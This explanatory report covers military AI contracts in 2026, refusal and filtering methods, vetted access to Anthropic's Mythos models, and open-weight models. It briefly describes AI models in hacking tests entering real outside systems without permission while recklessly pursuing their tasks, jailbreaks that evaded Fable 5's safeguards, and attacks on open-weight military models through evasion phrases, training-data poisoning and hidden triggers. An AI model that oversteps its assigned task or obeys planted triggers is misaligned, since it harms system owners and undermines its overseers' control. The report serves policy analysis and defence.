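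On March 2 OpenAI announced a contract addition that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially purchased data. Covering purchased data is a gain because agencies can often buy it legally. OpenAI also reported a promise that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract wording it published does not include that promise.

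Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that the promise was hard to believe because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. A former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The worry is reasonable, because an analyst studying a foreign network could end up profiling Americans and say the monitoring was unintentional.

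OpenAI puts more weight on technical measures. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. The company operates and can update its own "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are involved too. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

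OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so cloud-only access rules one out. That is mostly right for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But a weapon with a dependable connection could still take instructions from a remote model. The restriction also does not prevent staff from using the model for target planning, which they can do from an office.

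The company also says its limits would survive a change in the law, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the 2023 directive when it discusses testing, but the weapons limit depends on what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, without giving a date. This could soon matter because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

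### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

OpenAI believes its contract protects both of the limits Anthropic wanted. Amodei (2026) explained those limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, two days before OpenAI published its terms.

| Issue | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
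| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | Amodei's main example of surveillance that is legal but should be off limits | Named in the March 2 addition |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
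| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | No decisions that already require a person's approval |
| Enforcement | Contract terms | Contract terms, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on surveillance are fairly close, though OpenAI's wording is broader in one respect because it is not limited to "mass" surveillance. Anthropic's limit on weapons is much stricter because it would apply regardless of what the law allowed, while OpenAI's applies only where the department requires human control.

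OpenAI appears to have obtained stronger means of enforcement than Anthropic. A filter run by OpenAI could block an officer's request immediately, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. This makes the Pentagon's complaint about a supplier's veto harder to understand. Perhaps the department cared most about the principle of lawful use and was willing to tolerate filters from a company that accepted it.

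### Refusals, filters and government versions

Developers can build a use control into a general-purpose model in three main ways, and each has different blind spots on a classified network.

The first is a trained refusal. In post-training, developers give the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The resulting tendency is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it, and it works without monitoring. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. But a model has only the text and files it is given, so it can't verify an officer's authority or find out what happens to its answer afterward.

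A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that reads requests and answers and scores how likely each is to break a rule. Above a chosen score, it blocks the exchange or flags it for a person to check. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, but rare violations are hard to find. Suppose officers send 200,000 requests a day, and 20 of them break a limit. A filter that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would produce:

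20 × 0.90 = 18 correct flags

199,980 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000 false ones

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be a real violation. Someone has to read every flag, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance and permission to see the logs. OpenAI's cleared staff might have both, but they would see only what passes through OpenAI's system. If an officer copies the model's answer into other targeting software, the filter has no record of the strike that follows.

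The third method is for a developer to train a government version of its model to refuse less. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" work such as handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic built it with feedback from national security agencies. This is a sensible way to stop a model from refusing ordinary military work, but it doesn't make an officer's purpose any easier to detect than with the commercial version. The government version also needs its own tests, because further training may have changed refusals that the developer meant to keep.

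### "Minimal refusal rates"

On September 8, 2026, The Intercept published two articles based on more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. It had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

An updated OpenAI contract, labeled P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of P00003.

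OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. It says the document was an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it and before anyone signed.

The government's account changed several times:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this document was the signed version.
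3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time.
4. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
5. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
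6. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department, but they do not establish that OpenAI agreed to it. A clerical mistake is plausible, but the spokesman said "active", which would not exclude an earlier contract that the parties later replaced. The February 27 version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. Releasing that text would settle much of the dispute.

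A low refusal rate can be appropriate, as when a military lawyer asks a model to summarize the law on bombing bridges. But the clause, as reported, did not distinguish such requests from ones the model should decline. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the clause probably meant few or no safeguards. A better clause would name the tasks and set a separate refusal rate for each.

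Refusal rates also don't measure how well a model does the tasks it accepts. A supplier could meet a target for minimal refusals with a model that answers everything but does some tasks badly without saying so. That would matter to a military buyer because an officer can take a refused task elsewhere but may act on an inferior plan without knowing it is inferior.

### Companies inside the department

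The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI covered services as well as software. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, take part in its crisis simulations and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, as well as data for testing their models on defense tasks. The February 27 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

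Maven showed that developers test models without knowing how officers will use them, and this exchange could help with that problem. An engineer at a command might notice that staff trust a summary too much. Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessors. Both points can be right, since a supplier may know the most about a model's failures and still have reasons to play them down.

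The February amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The records for Google and xAI contain no such section. Its absence is weak evidence of looser oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

### Eight companies and GenAI.mil

In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) lists eight companies that will provide their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. The networks are Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for the most sensitive information.

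Announcing an agreement did not mean that a model was ready to use. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a Pentagon official, some companies had active contracts and others would sign theirs later. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was also unclear which companies had permission to operate on the classified networks. The eight companies also have different roles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said they included open-source developers, makers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft. A company that rents out computers may have much less influence over what a model refuses to do than the developer that trained it.

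Google's contract is classified, but *The Information* reported that it allows "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agreed that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". However, Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

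If these reports are accurate, the government could ask Google to loosen a filter that interfered with its work, but would have to persuade OpenAI to do the same. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called Google's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and the deal "shameful", according to Fortune (2026). Turner's criticism is strongest on enforcement, because Google apparently couldn't hold officials to a stated intention, though it could still influence those who take it seriously.

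Most military staff use AI on GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive but unclassified data that the Pentagon launched in December 2025. OpenAI announced in February that it would join, after months of debate over whether its employees would accept terms that allowed "all lawful uses" (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). By May, 1.3 million people had used the platform and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own.

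No contract could list everything those agents do. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects much of the benefit to come from help with paperwork, such as filling out forms and formatting talking points. Kahn supports giving staff several models because they can compare answers and learn that the systems differ, but also wants the department to train users against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A contract that requires lawful use doesn't address automation bias, because relying on a poor summary is usually legal.

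### Published policies and government exceptions

A company's public usage policy is a poor guide to what its military customers may do. Anthropic's published policy allows selected government bodies to analyze foreign intelligence but keeps its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Yet Anthropic's complaint describes Claude supporting military operations and software projects for offensive hacking. Nossel argues in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that the company's practice goes well beyond the letter of its published rules.

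The two may not strictly conflict, since Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation isn't "malicious". But an ordinary reader of the policy would not expect Claude to help with offensive hacking at all. Nossel also finds it unclear whether Anthropic considers its two remaining limits permanent or would drop them once Claude improves. The company's focus on reliability suggests it would eventually drop the limit on weapons.

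Published policies can also change quickly. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025. Companies could reduce the confusion by publishing the exceptions they make for governments, leaving out only details that would reveal a secret operation. OpenAI has partly done this by releasing some of its contract wording.

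Congress has little more information than the public does. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) asked in July how the department would prevent misuse of the eight companies' tools and how it would report on their use.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the secretary of defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. The four 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million, would pass that threshold if officials counted the maximum value instead of the money spent.

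Under the bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the companies would have to disclose their security practices and who can access their models' weights and training. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

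That last deadline gives companies some room for delay, because it runs only from when the problem is known to be material. Still, the bill is stricter than a related House amendment from June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), which proposed guidance on insider threats that no contractor would have to follow.

The Senate bill regulates the supplier but doesn't restrict how the military uses the model. OpenAI, for example, would have to tell the Pentagon within three days if a spy stole its model's weights. But the reported provisions would require nothing if an officer used the same model to profile thousands of Americans, as long as the model was secure and behaved normally. The reports also go to the Pentagon, which would already know what its own officers were doing. Gillibrand's separate June bill would ban the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, offensive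 fully autonomous weapons, and targeting or launching nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

Supplier rules are still useful for general-purpose models. A single stolen or sabotaged model could affect payroll, intelligence and planning at once, and the developer is most likely to discover the theft. But the threshold is based on a contract's dollar value, which is a poor measure of danger. A small company selling a narrow targeting tool for $20 million would be exempt, even if a flaw in that tool could kill people.

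### Replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state control everything around the model and treat the model as a replaceable part. They are concerned that a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders, by changing what the model refuses to do, updating the model or withdrawing service.

In Wei and Shu's design, a commercial model produces analysis in a standard format and cannot trigger any action. State-owned software assigns each task to a model, applies the military's own limits and sends difficult cases to senior staff. It also records the model's version, the request and any human intervention. A person must approve anything with serious consequences. Wei and Shu also propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. They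 did not test any of this, so the proposal does not show that such a system works.

The Pentagon already wants some of this. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the department says it is building systems that prevent dependence on one vendor. Being able to replace suppliers would also ease the conflict with them, because a company could decline some work without endangering an operation, and the government would have less reason to threaten it.

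The design is easier to apply to narrow tasks. Two vehicle detectors can return the same list of coordinates, but two language models may give an officer different plans, even in a standard format. As with Maven, tests of one model would reveal little about its replacement, so an untested backup offers little protection.

State ownership of the controls also would not resolve the dispute over surveillance and weapons. Wei and Shu would give the military control over refusal rules and use limits. This addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could veto how it uses AI, but not Anthropic's fear that the military might set those limits too loosely. The logs would help only if someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, had the right to read them.

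## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

An AI company can also limit who gets a model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

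### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, and in return, partners would share what they learned as far as they could.

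Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. That makes the ability hard to remove, because a model that can repair a program can usually also find ways to exploit it.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). It declined to name the new members (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

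### How large the jump was

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic itself found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. But when a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it is also advertising the product, so outside evidence matters.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It separated finding a flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use a known flaw to do something unauthorized. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models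 were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, those organizations were also searching much harder, Anthropic was paying for much of the work, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

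Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found a "step up over previous frontier models", particularly in multi-stage simulated attacks. But it could not determine whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

Anthropic's caution still seems reasonable. A jump in the ability to exploit flaws gives defenders less time to install patches, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors. But the delay could only be temporary. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the ordinary trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June.

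### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a public model of the same class on June 9, by which time it considered the safeguards strong enough for general access. It had judged existing safeguards inadequate less than three months earlier, and a week before the release it had written that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a filter flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and admitted that the filters caught some harmless requests.

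A false alarm does less harm when the request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused. A programmer whose ordinary question looks suspicious still gets a competent answer, so Anthropic can set the filters strictly. The company also began keeping customer data from these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic could then lift the safeguards separately for different users, as it set out at launch:

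| Version | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | General public |
| Mythos 5 for security | Lifted | On | Glasswing partners |
| Version for biology | On | Lifted | Selected life scientists |

This is more precise than giving someone the whole model or nothing, but it depends on the filters resisting jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks, but the British institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

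### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI adopted a similar approach for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, has three levels. The public gets the standard restrictions, verified defenders get looser filters, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks on systems they are testing. In addition to changing the filters, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer security requests.

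One of OpenAI's examples shows why filtering requests isn't enough. A user asks the model to demonstrate a published security flaw. A defender needs the demonstration to check that a repair works, but an attacker could use it on an unrepaired system. The public version of the model declines and suggests that the user apply for verification. OpenAI therefore checks the customer as well as the request, as DNA companies do.

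Verification also has to ensure that only approved users can access the account. Individuals using the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security. Organizations can attest that their login systems resist phishing, which is easier to arrange than an inspection but more prone to error.

Anthropic's arrangements have since become more like OpenAI's. In October it divided its verification program into three levels and moved Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. It now supplies Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations in much the same way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that such programs let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that can't get access may lose business to an equally skilled one that can.

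### The government's part

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave the government a role in choosing those users. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and to work with officials to select those partners. The relevant section does not authorize the government to require a license (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

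Ten days later, the government used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so an order aimed at foreign nationals led it to shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company later found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, shutting off Fable 5 removed little danger. Officials had helped test the model's safeguards before its release. Their letter gave no details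 of the concern, so they may have had evidence they didn't share.

The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

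Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The list of trusted partners was not public either. Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since details could help an attacker. Keeping the eligibility rules secret is harder to justify, because a hospital or a small software company needs to know how to apply.

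The government also influences outside testing. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

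### Firms with a model and laboratories with a pathogen

In June, Glasswing had about 200 members, close to the 230 organizations registered to hold select agents at the end of 2024. Both systems rest on the idea that a dangerous thing can be useful to the right people, so somebody should vet those who get access to it.

Registration covers only the agents and work that a laboratory has named. A bank that joins Glasswing to scan its payment software gets a model that can also write marketing copy, analyze contracts and look for flaws in a competitor's software. Anthropic can limit uses in its terms and check its logs for violations, but the bank could break those terms without a new model or new equipment.

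In some ways Anthropic has more control than the select agent program. It hosts the model, so it can watch requests as they arrive and close an account within minutes, whereas an inspector may visit a laboratory only occasionally. But Anthropic also sells the product it polices, so unlike the select agent program, it can lose sales by rejecting an applicant.

The number of users matters as well. Suppose each organization has a 0.2 percent chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach among *n* organizations is:

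1 − 0.998ⁿ

That comes to about 10 percent a year for 50 organizations, 33 percent for 200 and 86 percent for 1,000. The real risk per organization is unknown, and a breach that Anthropic notices quickly may do little harm. Still, Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, which is too many to vet as carefully as the first 50.

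Registration also remains useful because plague is dangerous no matter how many laboratories study it. But restricting a model loses much of its value once a rival sells a similar one to the public, since Anthropic has no authority over the rival's customers. Defenders can use the head start to repair software, and those repairs will still protect people after the restriction ends. The number of flaws fixed in time would therefore be a better measure of Glasswing's success than the number found. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck.

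### A purpose-built scanner

A company that buys a conventional security scanner knows what the tool does. It examines code or a network and lists possible flaws, and the buyer can test it on programs with known faults. It can't draft a ransom note or plan a break-in at another company. But narrow tools can also miss flaws that a more general model finds. Automated testing tools had run one faulty line in the video program FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw that Mythos Preview found.

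Anthropic also sells a scanner, Claude Security, that examines code and suggests repairs. In August, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the scanner now ran on Mythos 5. This lets many more customers benefit from the model's skill without open-ended access to it. A customer could still misuse the scanner by running it on another organization's open-source code and keeping the results, so Anthropic has reason to check what customers scan.

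### Models that entered real systems

Vetting is designed around the danger of people misusing a model, but during tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real outside systems without permission. Anthropic alone had disclosed four such incidents by September 10, the last of them in CBS News coverage that week.

Anthropic examined its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

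These were hacking tests, so they are weak evidence that a model would break into systems during ordinary work such as payroll. They are more relevant to Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos for authorized attacks on their own systems. Mythos 5 was one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Even if an honest, well-trained defender gave it a legitimate assignment, it could enter someone else's network.

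Background checks and usage policies do not address this, because the user has done nothing wrong. A military contract that allows any lawful use has the same gap, because it limits what officers may order but does not ensure that the model stays within the order.

The select agent program covers accidental releases as well as misuse. Vetted access to AI needs similar safeguards: networks with no route to outside systems, permissions that cover only the assigned task, and a person who can stop the model and must report when it exceeds that task. These safeguards are easiest to apply to a narrow tool. For example, a scanner that can only read code and write a report can't enter another company's network, even if it runs on Mythos.

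## Open-weight models and the proposal to keep military AI separate

Anthropic can close a Mythos customer's account because it controls access to the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power, so its rules on military use depend mostly on whether users choose to follow them. With open weights, a government can run a model without relying on its supplier, but an enemy can study the same model. In response, some researchers propose keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

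### Llama's license

Meta releases the weights of its Llama language models on certain conditions. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The policy lists these uses, along with guns and the operation of critical infrastructure, among activities that could kill or injure people. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same ban.

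Chinese military researchers used Llama anyway. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 1, 2024) described ChatBIT, a version of Llama 2 for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research academy. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In another paper, researchers at a state-owned aircraft company used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

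It is unclear how much the Chinese army gained from ChatBIT. Its developers reported that it beat some comparable models, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. They had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used in ordinary training. That comparison is a little unfair because fine-tuning needs much less data than pre-training. Cheung (2024) judged in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that ChatBIT appeared successful in demonstrations.

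Meta called any use of Llama by the Chinese army "unauthorized". Three days after the Reuters report, it opened the model to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for work such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, reported that the exception extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta had probably begun arranging so many partnerships before the Reuters report, although the timing of the announcement suggests a response to the Chinese papers.

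The ban still applies to everyone else. Llama 4's license, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, repeats the ban. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies to write to the company if they want to use Llama in a way the policy prohibits.

Meta's license restrains military use only to the extent that Meta can enforce it. Meta would have to discover a violation, find a court with power over the violator and win a penalty that the violator cared about. Lockheed Martin does business under American law and has a reputation to protect, so a written ban is probably enough to deter it. A Chinese military institute can run its copy offline, where Meta can't see it, and has little reason to fear an American lawsuit. Before Meta made the exception, its ban probably restrained American contractors more than the Chinese army.

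### Running a model without its supplier

Some newer open-weight models have licenses that do not ban military use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that does not restrict what people use the software for. Meta chose the same license for Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

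A government can run gpt-oss on a classified computer without OpenAI's involvement. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights therefore give a state more control than a closed model does. This is persuasive about suppliers, since Anthropic could not have imposed a continuing limit on a model that the Pentagon already held under an open license. Grogan's claim that open models have reached frontier performance is harder to accept, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026).

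The Pentagon is interested in open-weight models. In May 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). TechSpot saw the inclusion of NVIDIA and Reflection in that month's agreements as a move toward open models. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, is using NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in products for government agencies, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. But the department still depends heavily on suppliers of closed models. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models.

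Open weights can also undercut limits that a company places on its other models. OpenAI's classified agreement keeps its models in the cloud and off devices such as drones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud systems are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. OpenAI can't cut off gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

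OpenAI's technology is also part of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* says OpenAI would supply only an open-source model. If that is right, the military or a contractor could later give the model a larger role without OpenAI's help.

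### The argument for insulation

Khlaaf and colleagues worry more about what is in a commercial model and who else can study it than about who controls it. They argue that policymakers fixated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected the surveillance and targeting that militaries already did with AI. That focus led to rules based on computing power and proposals to restrict the release of weights. Almost no model at the time had crossed the main computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, which applied regardless of how a military used a model. Khlaaf and colleagues use Lavender and Gospel as their main cautionary examples, although they acknowledge that neither is a foundation model.

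This criticism was fair in 2024. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI was still testing whether the larger model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and it concluded that existing open models came close to matching it. The test was sensible but had no bearing on targeting. The criticism is less true of policy now that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the 2026 bills have drawn attention to surveillance and weapons.

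Developers train commercial models on text scraped from websites and sometimes on data bought from brokers, so the models contain information about real people. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that an adversary could use a model to profile or target a population whose data was used to train it. Researchers have recovered training examples by querying models, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data can make that data easier to reconstruct. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that no reliable method can stop personal data in these models from contributing to military targeting.

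The proposal to remove personal data from training is probably the weakest part of the argument. An army that wants a current target list would do better to buy location records or intercept phones than to rely on a model that may have retained someone's old address. In one of the paper's own examples, somebody used a face-search service to find web pages about strangers and gave the pages to a language model, which worked out their names and jobs. The model was useful because it could process new information, so removing personal data from its training might have made little difference.

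The security argument is stronger. If an army builds a system on an open-weight model, its enemies can get the same model and practice attacking it. Suppose an army fine-tunes gpt-oss to summarize social media posts about troop movements. The enemy downloads gpt-oss and experiments until it finds phrases that make the model ignore a post, then adds those phrases to posts that would reveal its own units. Fine-tuning may stop most of these phrases from working, but the enemy needs only one that still does. If each of 50 phrases had an independent 5 percent chance of still working, the chance that at least one did would be about 92 percent.

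An enemy could also tamper with a model before the army gets it. Someone could plant misleading pages on websites that developers are likely to train on, or hide a trigger that changes the model's behavior. The people hired to rate its answers could deliberately give bad scores. Weapons engineers usually guard against sabotage by keeping a record of where every component came from and who worked on it, a practice called traceability, but nobody has such a record for the data and labor behind a typical commercial model.

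Withholding weights gives more protection than Khlaaf and colleagues suggest. They think it does little to solve these problems, because attackers can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. But the work they cite on stealing a commercial model recovered only part of it, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of it and can test attacks in private.

They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, and ask governments to assess whether they could build foundation models exclusively for military use. They don't present this as a complete solution. A separate model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could see its answers might still extract information from it. Insulation would protect better against sabotage than against bad targeting recommendations.

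### What separation would require

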